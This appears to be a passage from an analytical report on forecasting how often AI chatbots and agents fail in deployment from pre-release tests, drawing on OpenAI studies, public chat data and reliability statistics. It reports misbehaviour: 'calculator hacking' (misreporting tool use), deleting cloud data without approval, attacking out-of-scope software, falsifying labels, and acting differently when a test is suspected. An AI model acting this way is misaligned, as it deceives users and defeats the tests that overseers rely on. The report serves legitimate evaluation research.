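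The largest miss was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This failure first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the deployed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to the environment. They suspect that their large environment errors arose because they generated replies through a different pipeline from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

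A prior with a normal shape and a width based on the typical error would have practically ruled out an error that large. OpenAI gives the median error of all the forecasts as a factor of 1.5, with the worst roughly ten times larger. If the errors followed a normal distribution on the log scale, a median of 1.5 would imply a transfer spread of 0.6. An error by a factor of 21 would then be five standard deviations out and should happen about once in two million forecasts, but it happened in a study with 60.

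The audit that looks for new kinds of failure has had one success, also with calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that auditing a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. This assumes that there were at most ten new types and that the audit catches any type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. One retrospective success with a fairly common failure is weak evidence for the second assumption.

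OpenAI has kept using the method, but its later forecasts for ChatGPT are harder to check. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, in July 2026, the simulation had changed so much that the company said it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's production rates. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 turns in the GPT-5.5 card to 8.6 in the GPT-5.6 card. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the new setup, so most of the drop must come from changes in the measurement, not the model.

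The environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with the new setup, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as lying about tools. Some of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, showed no calculator hacking. Given what happened with GPT-5.4, a developer should check zeros like this after release, even if they seem trustworthy.

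### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool responses, using about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent.

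The researchers measured realism by showing a judge model a real trajectory and a simulated one and asking which was real. When the tool simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, its rates of misaligned behavior were also close to those in real use.

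In one later check, OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of OpenAI employees' real use then showed increases similar in size to those predicted, though employees may use agents quite differently from customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations. Failure rates in these replies differed from the deployed rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the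 team used recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations two or three years old. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the deployed rate. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use.

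The forecasts were worst for failures connected with tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in six such categories about 37 times as large as those in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so it probably comes from a different calculation in which near-zero rates produce very large ratios. It is plausible that the errors were larger in those six categories, but not that they were 37 times as large.

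Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, and some failures are hard to identify without it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

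### Evidence from other developers

No other developer appears to have published test and deployed failure rates for the same failures side by side. Anthropic has some of the data needed for such a comparison. One of its system cards lists automated monitoring of pilot use and a test of destructive behavior based on resampling. But to calculate a prediction error, an analyst would need rates for the same failure, measured in the same way before and after release.

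Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though Petri uses invented scenarios about high-stakes misbehavior and WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. However, agreement between two tests doesn't show that either one predicts deployed rates, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect general quality.

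The public evidence on forecast errors comes from one company's chatbot over less than eight months. An analyst at another company can start with these error sizes but should assume a larger transfer spread.

### When a model recognizes a test

Simulation also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. They also had monitors check the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

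| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript labeled as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. Of the simulated conversations, 5.1% were labeled as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The labels seemed to depend largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations mistaken for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

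GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning much less often. We don't know how often it recognized a test without saying so.

A test failure rate is too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In the extreme case, suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and otherwise fails at a rate *q*. If it suspects a test in a share *w* of the runs, the test failure rate is (1−*w*)*q*, which understates *q* by a factor of 1/(1−*w*). This factor is 1.7 when *w* is 40%, which is small next to the other errors in a forecast, but it rises to 100 when *w* is 99%, which makes the test nearly worthless.

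The share can change from one release to the next, so an analyst can't reuse a correction measured on an earlier one. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found explicit signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. In the extreme case above, that increase would make Astra appear to fail 19% less often than GPT-5.5 if the two models behaved identically whenever they didn't suspect a test. Replaying real work doesn't remove the problem. In simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

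These figures probably understate awareness because they include only what a model writes down. The news site Transformer points out that Astra verbalizes less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate may be higher. Unverbalized awareness could change the interpretation of one of Apollo's tests, in which Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. For awareness alone to explain that drop, Astra would have had to suspect a test in more than 99.5% of runs. That is far above the recorded 41.1%, but it is more plausible given that models in this family can recognize nearly every conventional test when asked. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

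Comparing models only on runs where neither shows awareness of being tested can partly check whether that awareness explains the difference in their failure rates. In the Codex simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and about 57% fewer on those runs. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't account for the improvement, although unexpressed awareness still could.

Awareness of being tested can also raise a test failure rate. A model may be careless if it thinks it is in a toy environment where nothing real is at stake. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked external software projects that were beyond the scope of its task, and it frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described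 parts of real environments as simulated before taking similar actions. An analyst who adjusts a prior for awareness should therefore widen it in both directions, with more room above the test result than below it if a model would try to hide the failure.

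## Correcting for a different mix of prompts

Red teams fill their test sets with kinds of prompt that ordinary users rarely send. An analyst who knows how common each kind is in real use can correct for this with simple arithmetic. Software engineers have done so for decades using an *operational profile*, which lists the kinds of input a program receives and how often each occurs in actual use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines it as a probability distribution over all possible inputs. Since nobody can list every input, testers usually divide inputs into classes and estimate how often each class occurs. A chatbot's operational profile is the mix of prompts in its real traffic.

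### Weighting each class by its share of traffic

The basic correction multiplies each class's test failure rate by its share of traffic and adds up the results:

deployed failure rate = Σ (traffic share of class *i*) × (test failure rate in class *i*).

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot for harassment with 2,000 prompts in four classes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Class | Share of traffic | Test prompts | Failures | Test failure rate | Expected failures per 100,000 turns |
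|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 95% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Jokes and fiction | 4.5% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 90 |
| Quarrels with real people | 0.48% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 48 |
| Explicit requests for abuse | 0.02% | 500 | 200 | 40% | 8 |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 235 | 11.75% | 241 |

The raw failure rate is 11.75% and the corrected rate is 0.241%, about 49 times lower. The correction also changes which classes of prompt produce the most failures. Explicit requests for abuse produced 85% of the failures in testing but would produce only about 3% of those in use. Everyday requests, on which the model failed once in 1,000 tests, would produce more failures in use than any other class.

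An analyst can reuse the same test results for a product with a different mix of prompts. If a storytelling app gets 39% everyday requests, 60% jokes and fiction, and 1% quarrels, the same calculation gives 1,339 failures per 100,000 turns, more than five times as many as for the chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a profile for the "average" user may not describe any actual user, so an analyst may need several profiles.

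The classes also have to reflect how features of the input occur together. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a hospital program whose patients are 45% male and 10% pregnant. A tester who treats the two features as independent will make 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men. Likewise, knowing the share of chatbot traffic in each language and the share on each topic isn't enough if the mix of topics differs between languages.

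### Importance weights

The correction can also work prompt by prompt. A prompt's *importance weight* is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test set. Everyday requests make up 95% of traffic and half of the test set, so each one gets a weight of 1.9. Explicit requests for abuse make up 0.02% of traffic and a quarter of the test set, so each one gets a weight of 0.0008. The weights of the failed prompts add up to 4.82, and dividing that by the total of 2,000 prompts gives the same 0.241% as before.

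An analyst can also weight prompts without sorting them into classes, by training a classifier on equal numbers of test prompts and real ones and using its odds that a prompt came from traffic as that prompt's weight. This works badly if the two sets are easy to tell apart, as OpenAI's conventional tests and real conversations were for GPT-5.2. Most test prompts then get a weight near zero, and the few that resemble real traffic determine the result.

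The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of prompts. In the four-class example it is 2,000²/3,651, or about 1,096, so reweighting reduces it by nearly half.

A single heavily weighted prompt can make the estimate far less reliable. Suppose a test set has 999 hostile prompts and one everyday request, and everyday requests make up 95% of traffic. The everyday request gets a weight of 950 and the others about 0.05 each, which gives an effective sample size of 1.1. If the model passes that one prompt, the estimated failure rate can't exceed 5%, and if it fails, the estimate is at least 95%. A prompt that carries a share *s* of the total weight limits the effective sample size to 1/*s*², however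 many other prompts there are, so a prompt with 10% of the weight limits it to 100. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to steady the estimate, but this pulls it back toward the raw test rate.

The effective sample size can also be large when the estimate is imprecise. In the four-class example it is 1,096 prompts, but the rarity of failures limits the precision. The single failed everyday request accounts for 39% of the estimate. With no failures in that class, the estimate would have been 146 per 100,000, and with three it would have been 431. A better measure applies the same formula to the weights of the failed prompts only, which gives 4.82²/4.45, or 5.2. After reweighting, the 235 failures the developer saw give only about as much precision as 5 equally weighted ones.

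Overrepresenting a dangerous class of inputs can improve the estimate, though. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a program that fails only on one class, which makes up 1% of use and fails 10% of the time. If a tester runs 1,000 tests in proportion to use, ten come from this class, and there is a 35% chance that none of them fails. If 100 of the 1,000 tests come from this class instead, about ten should fail, with a 90% chance of between 6 and 15 failures. The effective sample size drops from 1,000 to 917, but the estimate is much better because it is based on about ten failures instead of one.

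For a fixed number of tests, the estimate is most precise when each class gets a number of tests proportional to its traffic share times the standard deviation of a single result, √(θ(1−θ)), where θ is the failure rate in the class. (Littlewood and Strigini mistakenly give the variance instead.) In the four-class example, that means 1,586 everyday requests, 333 prompts for jokes and fiction, 76 for quarrels and 5 for abuse. The standard error would fall from 44% of the estimate to 35%. A red team has good reasons to try more than five explicit requests for abuse, other than estimating the overall deployed failure rate. The allocation depends on guessing the failure rates in advance, and Littlewood and Strigini caution that a wrong guess can do more harm than good.

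### Test prompts that fail more often than real ones

This correction assumes that, within each class, test prompts cause failures as often as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for reusing test results in a new environment. The condition is hard to meet for chatbots because the classes usually describe topics, while failures also depend on a prompt's wording, the length of the conversation and the user's persistence.

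The assumption doesn't hold when someone chooses test prompts because the model fails on them. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of real prompts about quarrels and never on the rest. A developer tries 10,000 of these prompts and keeps only the 100 on which the model fails. The test failure rate is then 100%, and multiplying it by quarrels' 0.48% share of traffic gives 480 failures per 100,000 turns, when the true figure is 4.8. Reweighting corrects for how common quarrels are, but not for how the developer chose the prompts, so the estimate is 100 times too high.

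Reweighting results from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts would still leave a milder version of this error. If 2% of ChatGPT's turns were on topics related to harassment (a made-up share), GPT-5.4's 21% test failure rate would give 420 failures per 100,000 turns, while the measured rate was 63.4.

A developer can correct for the selection if it kept a record of how prompts were selected. For example, if it kept all 100 failing prompts and a random 100 of the 9,900 that passed, weighting each passing prompt by 99 and each failing prompt by 1 brings the failure rate back to 1%. If the developer discarded every passing prompt, reweighting can't account for them, and the next model may fail on some of them. Tests can also understate the failure rate, because test writers tend to write short, clear prompts, and a model may fail more often in the middle of a long, confused conversation on the same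 topic.

A class that the tests never covered is a simpler problem but can be just as serious. If 1% of traffic involves uploaded images and nobody tested any, that class could add from 0 to 1,000 failures per 100,000 turns. An analyst who leaves it out and rescales the other shares assumes that it fails at their average rate. A Jeffreys prior for the missing class has a mean of 50%, so it would add 500 failures per 100,000 turns, far more than the tested classes contribute. The sensible choices are to test the class, borrow a failure rate from similar classes, or calculate the worst case.

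### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) take the worst-case approach in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They consider systems such as nuclear reactor shutdown software, which must pass every test before anyone relies on it. For example, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

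If the tests match real use, a program with failure probability *q* passes *N* independent tests with probability (1−*q*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3.0/*N*. Bishop and Povyakalo extend the calculation to tests that don't match:

1. Let class *i* have *n*ᵢ tests, a traffic share *p*ᵢ and an unknown failure probability *q*ᵢ. The probability of passing every test is the product of (1−*q*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ over all classes.
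2. Keep every combination of failure probabilities for which that product is at least α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence.
3. Among these combinations, look for the one with the highest deployed failure rate, Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.
4. To make the search easy, replace (1−*q*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ with e^(−*n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is never smaller. This lets in some extra combinations, so it can only raise the bound. After taking logarithms, the condition is Σ*n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ ≤ ln(1/α), or about 3.0 for 95% confidence.

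The 3.0 works like a budget. Each unit of failure probability in class *i* costs *n*ᵢ and adds *p*ᵢ to the deployed failure rate. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget where it buys the most, in the class with the largest ratio of traffic to tests:

upper bound = ln(1/α) × max(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ).

If that class had fewer than three tests, its failure probability reaches 100% before the budget runs out, and the rest of the budget goes to the class with the next-largest ratio. Raising the failure probability of an untested class uses none of the budget, so in the worst case that class fails every time.

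This bound is larger than the one for matching tests by a factor of max(*p*ᵢ*N*/*n*ᵢ), the largest importance weight. So *N* mismatched tests without a failure support the same bound as a smaller number of matching tests, *N* divided by the largest weight. If the developer in the four-class example had found no failures of some other kind in the 2,000 prompts, the 95% bound for that kind would be 1.9 × 3.0/2,000, or about 285 per 100,000 turns, instead of 150 with matching tests.

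Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes. One class makes up 0.2% of the expected traffic, so it gets six tests. The table gives the bound if that class, or any other, is ten percentage points more common than expected.

| Tests | Real traffic | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | As expected | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | Rare class at 10.2% | 5.1% |
| 3,300, with 300 more in the rare class | Any one class ten points higher | 0.23% |
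| 4,500, with 300 more in every class | Any one class ten points higher | 0.10% |

The 5.1% is slightly too high because of the approximation in step 4, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Either way, six tests were enough when the class was rare but far too few once it made up a tenth of traffic. Adding 300 tests to that class brings the bound almost back to the original. It stays a little higher because the extra traffic could go to another thinly tested class instead. In general, if a class's share of traffic might be Δ*p* higher than expected, adding *N*Δ*p* tests to that class keeps the increase from raising the bound.

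The example also shows why an analyst shouldn't put the effective sample size into the 3.0/*N* formula. With the rare class at 10.2%, the effective sample size of the 3,000 tests is 498, which would give a bound of 0.60%, almost seven times too low. This calculation is algebraically the same as an older formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which Bishop and Povyakalo show can be unsafe. They put its result at 0.207%, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.0. The effective sample size works if failures are spread evenly over the classes, but in the worst case they are all in the class with six tests.

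If nobody knows what mix of prompts users will send, spreading tests evenly across the different kinds is a reasonable precaution. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a program with two branches of equal length and assumes every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. If 99% of the test runs go down one branch and users later divide evenly between the two, his bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If the tests divide evenly and 99% of users go down one branch, the bound doesn't rise.

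Bishop and Povyakalo's bound applies only to tests that found no failures, and it still assumes that test prompts fail as often as real ones in the same class. It is also a limit rather than a prior, because it doesn't show which rates below it are more likely. An analyst can use it to check that the upper tail of a prior isn't too thin.

### HIP-LLM

A Bayesian model can combine the classes and produce a full distribution. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called HIP-LLM. It divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It estimates the probability of success, so the failure rate is one minus that probability.

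Each subdomain's success probability has a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν, the sum of its two pseudo-counts. All subdomains in a domain share the same μ and ν, which the model estimates from their combined results. For given values of μ and ν, a subdomain with *C* successes in *N* tests has a posterior mean of

(C + μν) / (N + ν).

Suppose μ is 0.9 and ν is 50. A subdomain with 7 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 0.87, close to the domain's mean, while one with 700 in 1,000 gets 0.71, close to its own results. This is called *partial pooling*. A subdomain with no tests gets 0.9, which is only as reliable as the assumption that it resembles the others in the domain. In the harassment example, pooling everyday requests with explicit requests for abuse would be a mistake, because their failure rates differ by a factor of 400.

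HIP-LLM next applies the operational profile. It weights the subdomains by their shares of use to get a result for each domain, then weights the domains to get a result for the whole model. The shares can be fixed numbers or have their own distributions.

The "imprecise probability" in the name refers to using a set of priors instead of a single one. The priors on μ and ν have four parameters in total, and the analyst gives a range for each. HIP-LLM computes the posterior for many combinations within those ranges and reports the highest and lowest curves. A wide gap between the curves means the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior.

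After choosing ranges for a prior's parameters, the analyst should check whether any combination of their endpoints gives a prior that the expert would reject. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an expert who thinks the success rate in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9, and they translate this into a beta prior for μ with its first parameter between 8 and 18 and its second between 2 and 4. But those ranges allow a first parameter of 8 with a second of 4, which gives a mean of 0.67.

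### How well HIP-LLM did in experiments

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no real usage data, so they set the shares in proportion to the size of each benchmark, which gave coding 14.9% and reading 85.1%.

The most useful experiment varied the mix of reading benchmarks. GPT-4o got 90.9% of questions right on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high school exam questions. Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84% on the same sets. The table applies a weighted sum to those scores.

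| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o failure rate | Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

An analyst who doesn't know the mix could therefore be off by a factor of three for GPT-4o but only about 1.5 for Sonnet. The mix matters more when failure rates differ more between classes, and for harmful content they can differ by much more than they do here.

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.60% and compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods, using both correct and incorrect shares for the subdomains. With 1,900 simulated tests, a plain beta prior for each subdomain was off by 1.27 percentage points when the shares came from the dataset sizes and by 0.78 points when they were correct. HIP-LLM's errors were similar, at 1.09 to 1.47 points with the wrong shares and 0.44 to 1.22 points with the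 correct ones. With ten times as many tests, the plain method did better with the wrong shares (0.47 points) than with the correct ones (0.68). That is probably luck, since errors of this size fall within the method's own 90% intervals. The wrong shares were also too close to the correct ones for the experiment to show much about the value of knowing the traffic.

Some of HIP-LLM's published results can't be right. In the larger simulation, two of its ranges for the median lie entirely outside the 90% intervals for the same quantity. The text also ranks GPT-4o second overall, although the reported benchmark scores and weights put it last, at about 68% success, compared with 80% or more for the others. The model's equations don't depend on these results, but an analyst should recheck any code before using it.

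Other experiments tested HIP-LLM's assumptions. Counting a coding task as a success if any of three attempts worked, instead of only the first, raised Sonnet's success rate on one benchmark from 47.1% to 49.4%. HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, as they would be if each began in a new chat. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session to see how much context built up, then raised the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. The overall estimates shifted smoothly, but this shows only how HIP-LLM responds to a different input. They say HIP-LLM isn't suitable for agents or long conversations, where one task affects the next.

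None of the experiments involved rare failures. The researchers' standard ranges for the prior on μ allow average success rates from 8% to 92%, which is reasonable for coding benchmarks but not for a chatbot that produces harassment in 0.06% of its turns. With only two subdomains in each domain, the data also contain little information about ν, so the prior largely determines how much the subdomains influence each other's estimates. For rare failures, an analyst would need more subdomains and a prior for μ concentrated near 100% success.

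### When the traffic shares are uncertain

The traffic shares are also estimates. In a later version of their paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest collecting usage logs, sorting the tasks into classes, counting them, and updating the shares as new logs arrive. Suppose the developer in the four-class example sorts 10,000 random turns and finds 9,500, 450, 48 and 2 in the four classes. The last share is very uncertain because it depends on two turns. But sampling error in all four shares contributes only about 10 failures per 100,000 turns to the standard error of the final estimate, while the small number of weighted test failures contributes about 105. The developer would gain far more precision by testing more everyday requests than by sorting more logs.

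To include both errors in the prior, an analyst can draw a set of shares from a *Dirichlet distribution* (the extension of the beta distribution to more than two classes) and a failure rate for each class from its own beta distribution. The analyst then weights each class's failure rate by its share and adds the results. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution for the deployed failure rate.

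Sampling error is often the smallest part of the uncertainty. The classifier that sorts the logs has false positives. If it labels 0.1% of everyday requests as requests for abuse, the measured share of abuse requests will be about 0.12% when the true share is 0.02%. Traffic also changes after the logs end. Moving a share of traffic from one class to another changes the deployed failure rate by that share times the difference between the two classes' failure rates. Moving one percentage point of traffic from everyday requests to jokes and fiction adds 19 failures per 100,000 turns, while moving it to explicit requests for abuse adds 399. The shares of the classes with the highest failure rates therefore need the most attention, even when those classes are tiny.

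At OpenAI, changes in traffic would have made the GPT-5.4 forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most, but ChatGPT was a mature product with recent logs. Littlewood and Strigini note that forecasts of how people will use new software are often wrong, and that adding a feature can change how often people use the existing ones.

A developer with no logs does better to estimate the failure rate separately for each plausible mix of prompts than to average the mixes into one. Suppose the chatbot is new, and the developer thinks it equally likely that people will use it as a general assistant or mainly for stories. Averaging the two mixes gives 790 failures per 100,000 turns, a rate that neither kind of use would produce. A prior with half its probability around 241 and half around 1,339 better describes what the developer knows, and the first weeks of traffic should show which half to keep.

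## Estimating a conversion factor from earlier releases

A developer that has released models before can calculate a conversion factor for each one by dividing its deployed failure rate by its test failure rate. This factor includes the combined effect of every difference between testing and real use, including how testers chose prompts within each class, which reweighting can't correct for. It doesn't show which differences caused the gap. How useful the factor is for predicting the next model's failure rate depends on how much it changes between releases.

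Williams and colleagues published both rates for nine kinds of harmful content in four OpenAI models. The test failure rates come from Challenging Prompts. They didn't publish the ratios, so the factors in this table and the spreads and pooled estimates that follow are new calculations from their rounded figures. A factor of 0.003 means that each percentage point of test failures corresponds to 3 failures per 100,000 real turns.

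| Failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Log-scale spread, first three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.0129 | 0.0080 | 0.0227 | 0.0164 | 0.52 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.0196 | 0.0048 | 0.0119 | 0.0055 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 0.0080 | 0.0036 | 1.00 |
| Hate | 0.0010 | 0.0024 | 0.0085 | 0.0068 | 1.09 |
| Harassment | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 | 0.41 |
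| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0027 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | no test failures | 0.33 |
| Self-harm | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0.0028 | 0.20 |
| Violence | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |

Extremism has no conversion factor because none of the four models failed any of the extremism test prompts. The factors for the other categories range from about 0.0008 to 0.023, a 30-fold difference, so a single factor for all harmful content would be badly wrong for some categories.

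### How much the factor moves between releases

To forecast GPT-5.4, a developer would have had only the first three columns. The spread of the factors in those columns shows how far a forecast based on them is likely to miss:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each factor, so that doubling and halving count as equal changes.
2. Subtract the category's average logarithm from each of its three values.
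3. Square the 24 differences and add them up, which gives 6.69.
4. Divide by 16 (24 values minus the 8 averages estimated from them) and take the square root.

The result, 0.65, is the typical distance between one release's factor and the category's true average. Because the developer estimated that average from only three releases, they multiply the spread by √(1 + 1/3) to account for the estimate's uncertainty. This gives a transfer spread of about 0.75 for a new release.

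An error of 0.75 on the log scale is a factor of about 2.1. If the log errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of forecasts will be within a factor of 2.1 of the deployed rate, and 95% will be within a factor of 4.3. For harassment in GPT-5.4, the average factor from earlier releases gives a forecast of 44 failures per 100,000 turns, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 190.

Some of that spread is counting noise. Two categories, hate and sexual content involving minors, account for about 65% of the squared differences. For sexual content involving minors, two of the three factors are based on a test failure rate of 0.9%. That looks like one failed prompt out of about 115, and one more failure would have halved the factor. Leaving that category out lowers the spread from 0.65 to 0.58.

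There is also reason to think 0.75 is too small. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 the conversion factor rose in all eight categories, by a factor of 2.2 on average, because test failure rates fell in every category but deployed rates fell in only five. Because the factors move together, the 24 of them contain much less independent evidence than 24 separate measurements would. Errors for different failures in the same release will also tend to go in the same direction, so a developer can't assume they will cancel out in a total.

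### A constant factor or a fitted curve

Using the average factor assumes that the deployed rate rises and falls in proportion to the test rate. Williams and colleagues made a looser assumption. For each category they fitted

ln(deployed rate) = α × ln(test rate) + β

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test rate. A constant factor is the special case in which the slope α is 1. If α is 0, the test result has no bearing on the forecast.

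Each curve has two parameters but is fitted to only three data points. Refitting the curves from the published rates gives slopes from −0.96 for sexual content to 0.80 for non-violent wrongdoing, and the slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. A curve with a negative slope predicts fewer failures in use for a model that does worse on the test, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2, so the curve predicted that failures in use would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000 turns, but they rose to 110.2.

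The table compares the two methods, with all rates per 100,000 turns. The constant-factor forecasts use the geometric mean of the three earlier factors.

| Failure | Constant factor | Log-log fit | Deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 44 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 15 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 30 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
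| Sexual content involving minors | 9.7 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | none | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The fitted curve's forecast was closer to the deployed rate than the constant-factor forecast in six of the eight categories that have both, despite the curve's strange slopes. Most of the slopes are well below 1, which keeps the curve's forecasts near the deployed rates of earlier models. Excluding non-violent wrongdoing, five of the seven constant-factor forecasts were within a factor of 2.1 of the deployed rate, which is about the share that a spread of 0.75 implies.

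Both methods' forecasts for non-violent wrongdoing were far off. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt, so its test failure rate was above zero only because of the Jeffreys half-count. The forecast implies that this adjusted rate was about 0.16%, which would mean the test set had roughly 300 prompts. From that rate, the curve predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the deployed rate was 16 times higher. The constant factor's forecast was even further off, and without the half-count it would have been zero.

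At the average conversion factor from earlier releases, 11.4 failures per 100,000 turns corresponds to a test failure rate of 6%, or about 18 failures in 300 prompts. Chance can't explain this miss, so either the factor or the test must have changed greatly.

### Whether the test rate helps at all

Within categories, the deployed failure rates of the first three models have a pooled spread of 0.43. The ratios of deployed rate to test rate have a larger pooled spread, 0.65. On this evidence, a developer would predict the new model's deployed rate better by assuming it will match its predecessors' rates than by assuming it will change in proportion to the test rate.

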